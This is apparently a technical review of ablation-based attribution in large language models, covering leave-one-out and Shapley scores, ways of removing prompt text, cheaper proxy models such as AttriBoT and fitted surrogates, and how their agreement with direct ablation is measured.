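# Proxy models for cheaper attribution in large language models

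## What ablation measures and why it is expensive

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one) based on the text so far. To answer a question, it picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The prompt often contains much more than the question, such as retrieved articles, a long contract or worked examples of the task. Attribution is the attempt to find out which parts of that material led to the response.

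Ablation is the most direct method of attribution. A researcher removes part of the prompt, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. The researcher can also switch off one of the model's internal parts instead. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing explanation methods follow this pattern. They differ in how they remove a part, which output they measure, and how they turn the measurements into a score for each part.

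Ablation identifies the parts of a prompt that cause a response, even if they don't support it. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that misreads a sentence and states something false. A search for supporting text would find none in the prompt, but ablation would identify the misread sentence because removing it would change the response.

### Segments, masks and the leave-one-out score

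Suppose the prompt consists of a question Q and a context C. The researcher first divides C into segments, which may be words, sentences, paragraphs or worked examples. Researchers can also remove components inside the network, such as attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Much of the mathematics is the same for segments and components. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) applied the same method to prompt text and attention heads.

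A mask is a list with one entry per part, 1 if the part stays and 0 if it is removed. An ablation run is a run of the model under one mask. The value function f(S) is the model's measured output when only the parts in the set S remain.

Researchers usually measure the log-probability of the original response, R. They feed R back into the model after the altered prompt and add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens. The model generates no new text, so random sampling doesn't affect the result. The sum can also cover only part of the response, as in *DeltaTrace* (2026), which scores a chosen span so that a researcher can attribute a final answer separately from the reasoning that precedes it. If a model's interface returns only text, researchers can use a similarity score instead of the probability. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and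 colleagues, 2025) turns each generated answer into a vector and measures how close it is to the vector of the original answer.

The simplest score for a segment s is its leave-one-out score:

log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without s)

In terms of the value function, this score is f with everything kept minus f with everything but s kept. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.7 means removing the segment roughly halves the probability of the response. A negative score means removing the segment made the response more likely. In most prompts, only a few segments score high. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted the sentences whose removal changes a statement's probability by a factor of two or more, and found few even in long contexts.

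### What counts as removal

A prompt has no neutral value to represent missing text, so the researcher has to decide what counts as removing a segment. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the segment's tokens. Deletion is easy, but it shifts the position of every later token and can leave broken sentences behind. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids the shift by leaving the tokens in place and blocking the model's attention to them.

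Another option is to replace the removed text with something else. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) turns "He is a green hand" into "He is a [MASK] hand", and DeltaTrace substitutes the internal vector of the token that normally marks the end of a text. The prompt-sensitivity paper claims that a mask token cancels the word's meaning without creating an input unlike the model's training data. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, disagree, reporting that masking produces degenerate outputs in models that generate text from left to right. They use deletion or replacement words from other examples instead. Their position looks safer for most current models, whose training data rarely includes a mask token.

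A token can also be averaged over. In the method of Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, the position stays but its content becomes unknown. They try every token v in the vocabulary, weight each by its probability given the rest of the prompt, and compute

log p(R | prompt) − log Σ p(R | prompt with v) × p(v | rest of the prompt),

where the sum runs over all v.

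Averaging over a word's possible values can give a very different score from deleting the word, as an invented example shows. A prompt contains the sentence "The meeting is on Tuesday", and the model, asked for the day, answers "Tuesday". Suppose that deleting "Tuesday" from the prompt lowers the log-probability of that answer by 4, making it about 55 times less likely, because the model now tends to reply that the prompt gives no day. If the rest of the prompt makes all seven days of the week equally likely, "Tuesday" gets a seventh of the weight in the average. The averaged probability of the answer therefore cannot fall below a seventh of the original, and the score cannot exceed log 7, or about 1.9.

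Researchers must also choose how to weight the replacements in the average. They can draw replacements without regard to the rest of the prompt, or draw only those that fit it. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Chen and colleagues showing that these two procedures give different attributions for the same model and input. Covert and colleagues argue that only replacements conditioned on the remaining features are consistent with the axioms of probability. Their argument is about coherence, so a researcher who wants to know what happens when a document is missing from a prompt may still have good reason to delete it.

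Experiments confirm that the choice of removal method matters. Basu and Chakraborty kept only the fifth of the tokens that an explanation marked as most important, and counted how often these preserved the model's prediction better than a random set of equal size. For a Llama 3.2 model on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, an explanation built from attention weights beat the random sets 86% of the time when the researchers deleted the other tokens, but only 43% of the time when they replaced them with words from other examples. For a Qwen 2.5 model on the same task, both figures were about 77%, so the size of the problem depends on the model. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods in Autoregressive Language Models* (2024) likewise found that erasing tokens, masking them or zeroing the attention to them gave inconsistent results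 between a fine-tuned and an instruction-tuned model, probably because the altered text was unlike what the instruction-tuned model had seen. Any estimate of an ablation score therefore applies to one way of removing tokens, and a comparison with direct ablation has to use the same one.

### A fact that appears twice

Let the prompt now state the day of the meeting twice, in two separate sentences. Let f be the rise in the log-probability of the answer over its level when both sentences are gone. One copy is enough for the model to answer correctly, so f takes these values:

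| Copies kept | Mask | f |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (1, 1) | 4 |
| First only | (1, 0) | 4 |
| Second only | (0, 1) | 4 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 |

The first and second copies each have a leave-one-out score of 4 − 4 = 0. Averaging over the word "Tuesday" in one copy would do little better, because the other copy makes "Tuesday" by far the most likely word for the gap.

This is a serious failure for anyone who uses attribution to check whether a response depends on the prompt at all. If a model answers from what it learned in training, every segment should score near zero. Leave-one-out gives the same near-zero scores here, even though the answer depends entirely on the prompt. The case is not unusual, because retrieved documents often repeat one another.

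The Shapley value and the Banzhaf value, both from cooperative game theory, avoid the problem by also measuring each segment's effect when other segments are absent. For a segment s and any set T of the other segments, the marginal contribution of s to T is f(T with s) − f(T). Both values are weighted averages of this quantity over every possible T, with weights given in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026). With n segments, the Banzhaf value gives each set T the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. The Shapley value gives each size of T the same total weight, 1/n, and divides it equally among the sets of that size.

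With two copies, there are only two sets T to consider. If T is empty, adding the first copy raises f from 0 to 4. If T contains the second copy, adding the first changes nothing. Each set has weight 1/2 under either scheme, so each copy's Shapley and Banzhaf values are both (4 + 0)/2 = 2.

The Shapley and Banzhaf values start to differ when a third copy is added to the prompt. A copy now contributes 4 only when both of the others are absent. That situation has a weight of 1/3 under Shapley and 1/4 under Banzhaf, so each copy has a Shapley value of 4/3 and a Banzhaf value of 1. The Shapley values always add up to the full difference between keeping everything and keeping nothing, which is 4, while the Banzhaf values here add up to 3.

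What leave-one-out misses in this example is an interaction, an effect of removing parts together that is not the sum of the effects of removing each alone. For two segments the interaction, measured with the other segments absent, is

f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither),

which comes to 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4. The negative sign marks redundancy. If the answer instead required two different facts, and f were 4 only with both present, the interaction would be +4. Leave-one-out would then give each fact a score of 4 and count the same effect twice. For larger groups the formula extends to an alternating sum over all subsets of the group.

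Interactions are not always present. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a response about the weather in Antarctica relies mainly on two sentences, and the effect of removing both is close to the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Additive effects like these take far fewer runs to estimate, so the compute required depends a good deal on how common they are.

### Counting the cost

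One pass of a model over a text, called a forward pass, takes about 2 × P × T arithmetic operations, where P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and T is the number of tokens. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses this rule to estimate the computation leave-one-out requires. Its examples from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, average about 41 sentences and 1,250 tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one pass over a prompt of that length takes about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ operations. Leave-one-out needs 41 more passes, each with a different sentence removed, for a total of roughly 7 × 10¹⁵ operations.

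The total grows with the square of the prompt's length, since a longer prompt requires more passes and more operations per pass. A prompt ten times as long, with sentences of the same length, would take about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations.

Some of this work is avoidable without approximation. In a left-to-right model, the internal results at each position do not depend on later tokens, so the results for everything before the removed sentence can be stored and reused. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel calculate that this halves the number of operations. In their tests, it made the computation about 1.6 times faster, with only small rounding differences in the scores.

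Measuring pairwise interactions among 41 sentences by removing every pair takes 820 more runs. Exact Shapley or Banzhaf values need f for every possible mask, and 41 sentences have 2⁴¹ masks, about 2.2 trillion. The number of runs also depends on how text is removed. The averaging method of Shilpika and colleagues needs a run with each token of the vocabulary in the gap, which means tens of thousands of runs or more for a single position. They suggest restricting the sum to the most likely tokens, but leave that to future work.

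In practice, researchers estimate the scores by sampling. LIME and Kernel SHAP, two widely used explanation methods, draw random masks and run the model under each. Liu, Yu and colleagues use 1,000 perturbed samples per prompt, so explaining 50 prompts takes 50,000 queries. At the prices they list for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model available only through a paid interface, this costs more than $100. That would be tolerable for a single audit, but their example is a user who wants to save money by cutting unneeded worked examples from a prompt template. The explanations cost that user more than the shorter prompt is likely to save.

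### Three kinds of proxy

The compute needed for attribution is the number of runs multiplied by the compute per run. A proxy is anything that uses less compute and whose output replaces ablation runs on the target model, the model whose behaviour the researcher wants to explain.

A **substitute model** reduces the computation needed for each run. The researcher gives the altered prompts to a smaller language model and uses it to score the target model's response. An 8-billion-parameter substitute for a 70-billion-parameter target cuts the operations per run by a factor of about nine, but the number of runs stays the same. The risk is that the smaller model relies on different parts of the prompt than the target does.

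A **fitted surrogate** reduces the number of runs. The researcher runs the target model under a sample of masks and fits a simple statistical model, linear or tree-based, that predicts f from the mask. In the Antarctica example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted a linear surrogate to 32 runs for a context of 98 sentences. The surrogate applies only to that prompt and response, and it is inaccurate if the sample is too small or the fitted form cannot express the interactions. For instance, an additive model cannot reproduce all four values of f in the table above.

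A **trained predictor** produces attributions for a new input without running any ablations on it. Its developers first collect ablation results for many inputs and train the predictor on them. This takes computation up front, so the method saves computation overall only if the predictor is then used on many inputs. The predictor may also fail on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

Papers use the terms "proxy" and "surrogate" inconsistently. *AttriBoT* and *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* use "proxy" for a smaller or cheaper language model. Thies and colleagues use it for a linear or tree-based model fitted to sampled runs, and the "Proxy" in ProxySPEX likewise refers to a set of fitted trees. Liu, Yu and colleagues also apply the word "surrogate" to their small language models. Readers therefore need to know which kind of proxy a paper means before they can interpret a claim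 that it is accurate or gives a tenfold saving.

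## How a proxy is checked against direct ablation

To check a proxy, researchers run direct ablations on the target model for a sample of inputs and compare the results with the proxy's estimates for the same inputs. If the two agree closely enough, they use the proxy alone on the remaining inputs.

Liu and colleagues followed this procedure to test AttriBoT, a set of shortcuts for estimating leave-one-out scores. They took about 1,000 questions from each of three question-answering datasets and removed each segment of every prompt in turn, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the target. Each proxy then scored the same segments for the target model's response rather than its own, so that both sets of scores applied to the same response.

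Real ablations take a lot of compute, so Liu and colleagues kept the prompts short. They cut Wikipedia articles to ten paragraphs and left out scientific papers with 60 paragraphs or more. This is hard to avoid, but it means the check covers shorter prompts than those where a proxy would save the most compute.

### Comparing scores segment by segment

The most common measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation between the target scores x and the proxy scores y:

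r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²),

where x̄ and ȳ are the means. It equals 1 when the proxy scores are an exact rising straight-line function of the target scores, so a proxy whose scores are all half the true size still does perfectly. The Spearman rank correlation applies the same formula to each segment's position in the ranking and ignores the size of the scores.

Suppose a prompt has six segments with these invented scores:

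| Segment | Target score | Proxy score | Target rank | Proxy rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 3.6 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5 | 6 |
| F | −0.1 | 0.05 | 6 | 5 |

The proxy is badly wrong about segment B, even though the Pearson correlation between its scores and the ablation scores is about 0.93. Removing B from the prompt makes the response about 3.3 times less likely, but the proxy predicts an effect of about 10% and ranks B fourth. The Pearson correlation is high only because both sets of scores contain one large value, for A. Without A, the correlation over the other five segments is 0.04. The Spearman correlation over all six is 0.77, which is a clearer sign of the problem, although the harmless swap of E and F also lowers it.

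Recall and average precision depend only on where the proxy ranks the important segments. Recall is the share of these segments that appear near the top of the ranking. If the important segments are A and B, and the proxy ranks them first and fourth, recall is one half for the top two places and 1 for the top four. Average precision also uses the fraction of the ranking that is important, counting from the top down to each important segment, and averages these fractions. The fraction is 1/1 at A and 2/4 at B, so the average precision is 0.75. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of this figure over many prompts.

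Pooling the scores from many prompts into one correlation can hide even more. Suppose one prompt has target scores of 6 and 5 and proxy scores of 5 and 6, and another has target scores of 1 and 0 and proxy scores of 0 and 1. The proxy gets the order wrong in both prompts, yet the correlation over the four segments is 0.92, because the proxy correctly scores both segments of the first prompt higher than those of the second. Such differences between prompts are common, for example because a longer response has more tokens whose log-probabilities can fall.

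A proxy can therefore have a high pooled correlation and still miss the second most important segment in a prompt, or even rank every prompt's segments backwards. The AttriBoT results show a milder version of this problem. Liu and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter proxy on HotpotQA, but the proxy's top ten omitted about 15% of the segments that mattered.

### Deciding which segments matter

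Recall and average precision need a rule for which segments count as important. Liu and colleagues use the generalized extreme Studentized deviate test, a statistical test for finding an unknown number of outliers. It starts with the largest of the N target scores and computes

G = (largest score − mean) / standard deviation.

The score is an outlier if G exceeds the critical value

(N − 1)t / (√N × √(N − 2 + t²)),

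where t is the upper critical value of Student's t-distribution with N − 2 degrees of freedom at a significance level of α/(2N). The researcher then removes that score and repeats the calculation on the rest, stopping when a score fails or after a maximum number of rounds. Liu and colleagues set α to 0.05 and the maximum to 50.

In the example above, A passes with a G of 1.95 against a critical value of 1.89, B barely passes (1.716 against 1.715), and C fails (1.32 against 1.48). The test therefore identifies A and B as important, but if B's score had been slightly lower, only A would have qualified. The proxy's average precision would then have been 1, even though none of its estimates had changed.

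The test also compares each segment's score with the others in the prompt. If nearly all the segments score zero and one scores 0.05, the test can mark that one as an outlier, although removing it barely affects the response. If half the segments matter equally, the test marks none of them. A fixed threshold, such as the factor-of-two rule that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use to count relevant sentences, avoids both problems. It would also pick A and B here, by a wider margin.

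### Predicting the output under a mask

A proxy can also be checked on its predictions for whole masks. This is the natural check for a fitted surrogate. If f̂(S) is its prediction of the value function f(S), then

R² = 1 − Σ(f(S) − f̂(S))² / Σ(f(S) − f̄)²,

where f̄ is the mean of f and the sums run over the test masks. An R² of 1 means that every prediction is exact, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than predicting the mean every time. Negative values are possible. Butler cites earlier work in which SHAP, a widely used way of estimating Shapley values, had an R² below zero on similar tasks.

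The linear datamodeling score (LDS) checks only the order of the predictions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compute it by drawing random masks and, for each one, adding up the attribution scores of the segments that remain. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between these sums and the probabilities that the target model assigns to the original response under the same masks.

The two measures can disagree. A surrogate that doubles every deviation from the mean ranks all the masks correctly, so its LDS is 1, but its R² is 0. LDS is enough for a user who only wants to know which segments matter more, but R² is better for predicting how far the probability will fall.

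Both measures depend on how the researcher draws the test masks. Cohen-Wang et al. and Butler both draw them uniformly from all possible subsets, so a typical mask removes about half the segments. For a context of 98 sentences, this almost never produces a mask that removes only one or two. A surrogate can therefore do well on these tests without accurately predicting the effects of small changes to the full prompt.

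### Removing the top-ranked segments

Another way to test a ranking is to remove the k segments at the top of it and run the target model again. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the result the top-k log-probability drop:

log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without the top k segments).

A larger drop means the method found more important segments. At k = 1, no method can beat exact leave-one-out, which by definition finds the segment with the largest drop. In the six-segment example, if the effects add up, removing the target's top two segments lowers the log-probability by 5.2. Removing the proxy's top two, A and C, lowers it by 4.3. The proxy's choice produces 83% of the possible drop despite missing B, because most of the drop comes from A.

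Removal tests often come in pairs. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) blanks out the top-ranked tokens in one test, which should greatly lower the probability, and all the other tokens in the second, which should preserve it. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) removes text step by step in ranked order and measures the area under the resulting curve. For models that return only text, *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) compares the new response with the original using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning.

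A fair comparison has to remove the same amount of text for each method. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that two existing measures fail to do this because they treat each token's attribution score, scaled between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping the token. A method whose scores average 0.6 keeps three times as many tokens as one whose scores average 0.2, and may look better only because the model sees more of the prompt. Huang and Chan raise every score to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of tokens. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 lowers their mean from 0.60 to 0.42.

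Which method scores best can also depend on the measure. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four attribution methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. With Qwen 3 8B on HotpotQA, AttriBoT had a top-1 drop of 92, compared with 45 for ContextCite, the linear surrogate of Cohen-Wang and colleagues. On LDS, ContextCite scored slightly higher, with 0.87 compared with 0.85 for AttriBoT. Trinh and colleagues explain that the top-1 drop closely resembles the leave-one-out scores that AttriBoT estimates, while LDS resembles the random ablations that ContextCite uses to fit its surrogate.

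Their results for Llama 3 8B on the same dataset cast more doubt on AttriBoT, whose top-1 drop was 23, against 42 for ContextCite. Exact leave-one-out would have scored at least 42, so AttriBoT's shortcuts must often have missed the most important segment.

### Baselines, noise and held-out data

An agreement score means little without a comparison. Random scores show how much agreement a method would get by chance, which can be high when a prompt has few segments. In the six-segment example, a random pair of segments contains on average one third of the two that matter. Liu and colleagues also compare their proxies with the target model's attention to each segment, with gradients, and with the similarity between each segment and the response, as measured by a small sentence-embedding model. The similarity baseline uses neither ablations nor the internals of the target model, so a proxy that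 cannot beat it has probably learned only that relevant-looking text tends to matter.

Baselines that need little compute sometimes perform surprisingly well. When the target was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, attention weights scored about 10 mAP points higher than with the Llama model, and AttriBoT was no longer the most accurate method at that level of compute. A proxy's advantage over a baseline on one target model may therefore disappear on another. A fair comparison also gives each method the same amount of compute, so *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* limits the total number of model calls for every method.

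Some disagreement between a proxy and direct ablation comes from noise in the ablation scores. If repeated ablation runs give different results, no proxy can match one set of them perfectly. Researchers can estimate this limit, called the noise ceiling, by running the ablations twice and correlating the two sets of scores. Suppose the noise in the two sets is independent and equally large, and the correlation between them is c. A proxy that predicted the true averages exactly would then have a correlation of √c with either set. If c is 0.81, the ceiling is 0.9, so a proxy with a correlation of 0.85 is close to the maximum.

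The ceiling is close to 1 when the target score is the log-probability of a fixed response. For example, Liu and colleagues saw rounding differences when they reused stored results, but these left the outliers almost unchanged. The noise is larger when the score depends on newly generated text or on another model's judgement. For this reason, *MaxShapley* (2025), which divides credit among the sources of a search answer, repeats its entire evaluation three times. Target scores estimated from random masks, as Shapley values usually are, also vary with the choice of masks.

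Testing also requires data that played no part in building the proxy. For a fitted surrogate, this means new masks of the same prompt. Butler chooses the settings of the fitted trees by cross-validation, in which each part of the sample serves once as test data, and then measures R² on 1,000 separate test masks per input. A trained predictor must be tested on new prompts, preferably including some from a different dataset. A substitute model involves no fitting, but researchers who try several should choose the best one on one set of prompts and report its accuracy on another.

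### Agreement with human annotators

Some datasets include human annotations of the important passages, and using them takes much less compute than thousands of ablation runs. These annotations usually identify text that supports the answer, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues call corroborative attribution. Ablation measures whether the text caused the model's response, which they call contributive attribution. A passage that states the answer may not have affected the response if the model had already learned the answer in training.

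*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) makes the same distinction and tests the two properties separately. In its tests, removing the selected sentences had a limited effect for every method, because models can write plausible text from memory.

Agreement with people is a poor check of a proxy, even when the target model mostly relies on the passages that people would choose. Suppose the target's top segment matches the annotators' choice in 80 of 100 prompts, and so does the proxy's. The target and proxy could still disagree with each other in 40 prompts, if each differs from the annotators on a different 20. An auditor is likely to care most about those 40, since they include the prompts where the target model relied on something unexpected.

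The AttriBoT results show that checking a proxy against annotations can overstate how well it matches the target model. At a speedup of about 300 times, AttriBoT's mAP against the HotpotQA annotations was only 10% below that of exact leave-one-out. Liu and colleagues note that their estimates held up better against the annotations than against the target model's own scores. This is likely because models of all sizes can find the sentence containing the answer but differ in how they use the rest of the prompt.

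*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) grades leave-one-out itself against human judgement. Five people marked the sentences most likely to have led an AI agent to its final action, and only sentences that all five marked counted as correct. Leave-one-out did well but not perfectly, with reported scores of 0.81, 0.94 and 1.00. A proxy that scored higher would be a worse estimate of leave-one-out, although it might still be useful for finding text that people consider relevant. *MaxShapley* separates the two kinds of agreement by reporting both overlap with human source annotations and rank agreement with full Shapley values.

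### When the ablations themselves mislead

A proxy can match direct ablation closely and still misrepresent the target model if the ablations are flawed. For example, the altered prompts may be unlike anything in the model's training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this concern by defining attribution scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of a valid intervention to within a set tolerance. Masking is valid only if the model saw masked text during training. The paper argues that, by this standard, methods that remove text from the prompts of ordinary models are not faithful.

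That seems too strict for many uses. Deleting one of ten retrieved documents leaves an ordinary prompt with nine documents. The objection is stronger when the segments are words, or when a random mask removes half the sentences of a connected argument. The model's output may then reflect the broken text more than the missing information. Broken text also complicates the comparison with a substitute model, because a small and a large model may react to it differently even if they use intact text in the same way. Repeating part of the check with another removal method would show how much of the disagreement comes from broken text.

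Huang and Chan try to separate some of these effects. In one version of their test, the model recomputes its attention for the altered prompt. In the other, they hold the attention at its original values, so the output changes mainly because the content of the removed tokens is gone. Their tests also blank tokens at random instead of removing every token below a cutoff. But a blanked token becomes a vector of zeros, which ordinary text never produces, so their altered prompts may not be more natural than prompts with words deleted.

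The other fault is that removing one segment at a time misses duplicated information, as in the example of the meeting day stated twice. Trinh and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six relevant passages, and measured how much the full context raised accuracy. With Qwen 3 32B, the passage that AttriBoT ranked highest produced 56% of that gain on its own, but removing it from the full context lost only 7% of the gain. This suggests that the other passages supplied most of the same information.

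An accurate proxy for leave-one-out will reproduce this blind spot, and comparing its scores with leave-one-out scores cannot reveal it. Liu and colleagues recommend removing duplicates from the prompt before computing the scores. This works for exact copies, but is harder when two documents state the same fact in different words. Testing the scores on masks that remove several segments together would expose the problem.

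### Benchmarks with a known answer

Several recent benchmarks avoid ablation by building prompts in which the important text is known in advance. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), for example, joins passages from two datasets so that the evidence is in the second part, then measures how much of the attribution falls on that part.

The largest failures come from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*. They hid a sentence giving a made-up password in a long irrelevant text and asked the model for the password. After confirming that the model answered correctly, they measured the hit ratio, which is the share of the total attribution that falls on the system instructions, the hidden sentence and the question. These are some of their results for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters:

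| Method | Hit ratio at 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio at 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| TokenSHAP (sampled Shapley values) | 15.5% | 3.7% |
| AtMan (suppressing attention to tokens) | 20.2% | 3.1% |
| AT2 (a linear model based on attention) | 20.4% | 5.6% |
| ABO (their own method) | 45.3% | 15.4% |

All the methods beat the uniform baseline, but the best existing one still put about 94% of its attribution on irrelevant text at 10,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such methods can be actively misleading for long prompts.

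However, the hit ratio may understate how well the methods work in practice. The uniform baseline implies that only about 72 of the 10,000 tokens were relevant. If each of those scored ten times as much as each irrelevant token, the hit ratio would be only 7%, even though the ranking would be perfect and a user who read only the top few segments would find what they needed. In another test, Zhang and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from question-answering prompts for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. With AT2's scores, accuracy fell from 82.1% to 81.2% as the share of deleted tokens rose from 10% to 50%. When they deleted 95%, accuracy was 36.2% with AT2's scores and 51.2% with ABO's.

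A known answer can also conflict with what the model did. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) gave models ten worked examples of a task, nine of which fitted two different rules. Only the remaining example showed which rule was right, so an attribution method ought to rank it first. With a small Gemma model, removing each example in turn ranked the decisive one first only 50% to 56% of the time on four of the five tasks of this kind and 92% of the time on the fifth, compared with 10% expected by chance.

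Ye and colleagues traced the failures to the model's default assumptions. On some tasks, the model nearly always applied the same rule when the decisive example was missing. On one of them, it answered 98% of questions correctly when that rule was right and 0.5% when it was not. When the rule was right, removing the example did not change the answer, so the example's low score was arguably correct, though Ye and colleagues treat it as a weakness of removal methods. A proxy that always ranked the decisive example first would do better on this benchmark but estimate ablation less accurately.

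The same issue arises in the main experiment of Trinh and colleagues. Their dataset has 1,987 questions, each with three passages from texts used to fine-tune the model and three from texts it had not seen. After the fine-tuning, scores fell for the three methods that rely on the probability of the response, because the model had already learned some of the material and depended less on the prompt. The rankings also changed, and those from before and after had an overlap of only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. When Trinh and colleagues adapted the methods to tell the fine-tuning passages from the unseen ones, the best was right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

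Trinh and colleagues argue that a passage that supports the answer should keep its score even if the model already knows what the passage contains. This is a reasonable requirement for a tool that finds evidence, but direct ablation would not meet it either, so the falling scores are not a sign that a proxy has failed to match the target model. However, a user cannot tell from a low score, even an exact one, whether the passage was irrelevant or the model already knew its content.

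## Running the ablations on a smaller language model

The most thoroughly tested way of running ablations on a smaller model is AttriBoT (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel), which combines a substitute model with several other shortcuts.

### Scoring the target model's response

The target model first reads the full prompt and writes a response, R. The researcher then runs leave-one-out on the substitute, using the same prompt and the same R. The score for segment s is

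log p′(R | Q, C) − log p′(R | Q, C without s),

where p′ is the substitute's probability.

The substitute computes the log-probability of the target's response, R, instead of writing its own answer. A small model might answer the question differently, and the ablations would then explain the wrong text. The substitute doesn't have to assign R a high probability, because the method only requires that removing a segment has a similar effect on R's log-probability in both models. Suppose the target gives R a log-probability of −3 and the substitute gives it −12. If removing a sentence lowers these to −7 and −16, both models give the sentence a score of 4.

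It also needs only the response text from the target, so a researcher can use it when the target's probabilities are unavailable.

The ideal speedup is the ratio of the target's parameter count to the substitute's. For a 70-billion-parameter target, that is 70/8 = 8.75 with an 8-billion-parameter substitute and 70 with a 1-billion-parameter one.

### How closely the small models matched

Liu and colleagues used two targets, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The Llama substitutes had 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters, and the Qwen substitutes had 32, 7, 3, 1.5 and 0.5 billion. The prompts came from these three datasets:

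| Dataset | Context | Segments | Average number of segments | Average tokens | GPU-seconds to write a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | A Wikipedia article | Sentences | 50.1 | 1,592 | 19.6 |
| HotpotQA | Paragraphs from several Wikipedia pages | Sentences | 41.2 | 1,249 | 18.0 |
| QASPER | A paper on natural language processing | Paragraphs | 38.2 | 4,116 | 51.7 |

For SQuAD 2.0, they kept only questions that can be answered from the first ten paragraphs of the article. This probably makes it easier for the models to agree, since the prompt always contains the evidence.

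On HotpotQA, the Pearson correlation with the target's sentence scores fell from 0.94 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.88 for the 1-billion-parameter one. The square of the correlation, which gives the share of the variation in the target's scores that a straight-line fit can explain, fell from about 88% to 77%. The unexplained share nearly doubled, from 12% to 23%. Both correlations pool scores from many prompts, which can hide errors within each prompt.

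Mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a substitute ranks the target's most important segments near the top, also fell as the substitutes got smaller. The small models still did better than many baselines that used far more compute. ContextCite, which fits a linear surrogate to runs of the target itself, needed orders of magnitude more compute to match AttriBoT's accuracy. This comparison somewhat favours AttriBoT because it measures agreement with leave-one-out scores, which ContextCite does not estimate directly. The results for Qwen followed nearly the same pattern, except that the attention baseline was unusually strong.

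Liu and colleagues also tried substitutes from other model families. They paired the Llama target with Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the Qwen target with Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The method still worked, but it was somewhat less accurate than with substitutes trained on the same data as the target or trained to imitate its outputs (distilled). The correlations of 0.94 and 0.88 are therefore best read as results for a favourable case. Many closed models have no small model in the same family with public weights, so a researcher studying one has to use a substitute from another family.

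### Evidence from newer models

The closest thing to a replication on newer models gives a less encouraging picture. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares the leave-one-out scores of open models with those of six hosted target models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the substitute, agreement depended heavily on the prompt. The paper ranks the prompts by how strongly the passage supported the substitute's answer. In the top third, the squared correlation between the sentence scores was 0.59, and the two models agreed on the most important sentence 82% of the time. In the other two thirds, these figures fell to 0.16 and 49%. (All four are medians over the six targets.)

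AttriBoT's best case had a squared correlation of 0.88, but the two experiments used different models, questions and prompts, so the gap could have several causes. One possible cause is the type of question. The answer "true" usually depends on one sentence, but "false" often depends on something the passage leaves out, and removing a sentence can't measure the effect of missing text. In the top third of prompts, the substitute answered "true" at least 82% of the time. This suggests that a substitute is most reliable when the answer depends on a single clear statement, which is also when a reader could most easily find the evidence without an attribution method.

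A second experiment used substitutes to explain the actions of AI agents. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) asked 1,041 questions about recorded actions by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, such as which earlier step supplied a ZIP code. They ran leave-one-out on three small models from different families, which took about 41 runs per question. The top-ranked step matched the annotated source 45% of the time with a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, 34% with the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 and 32% with a 2-billion-parameter Granite model.

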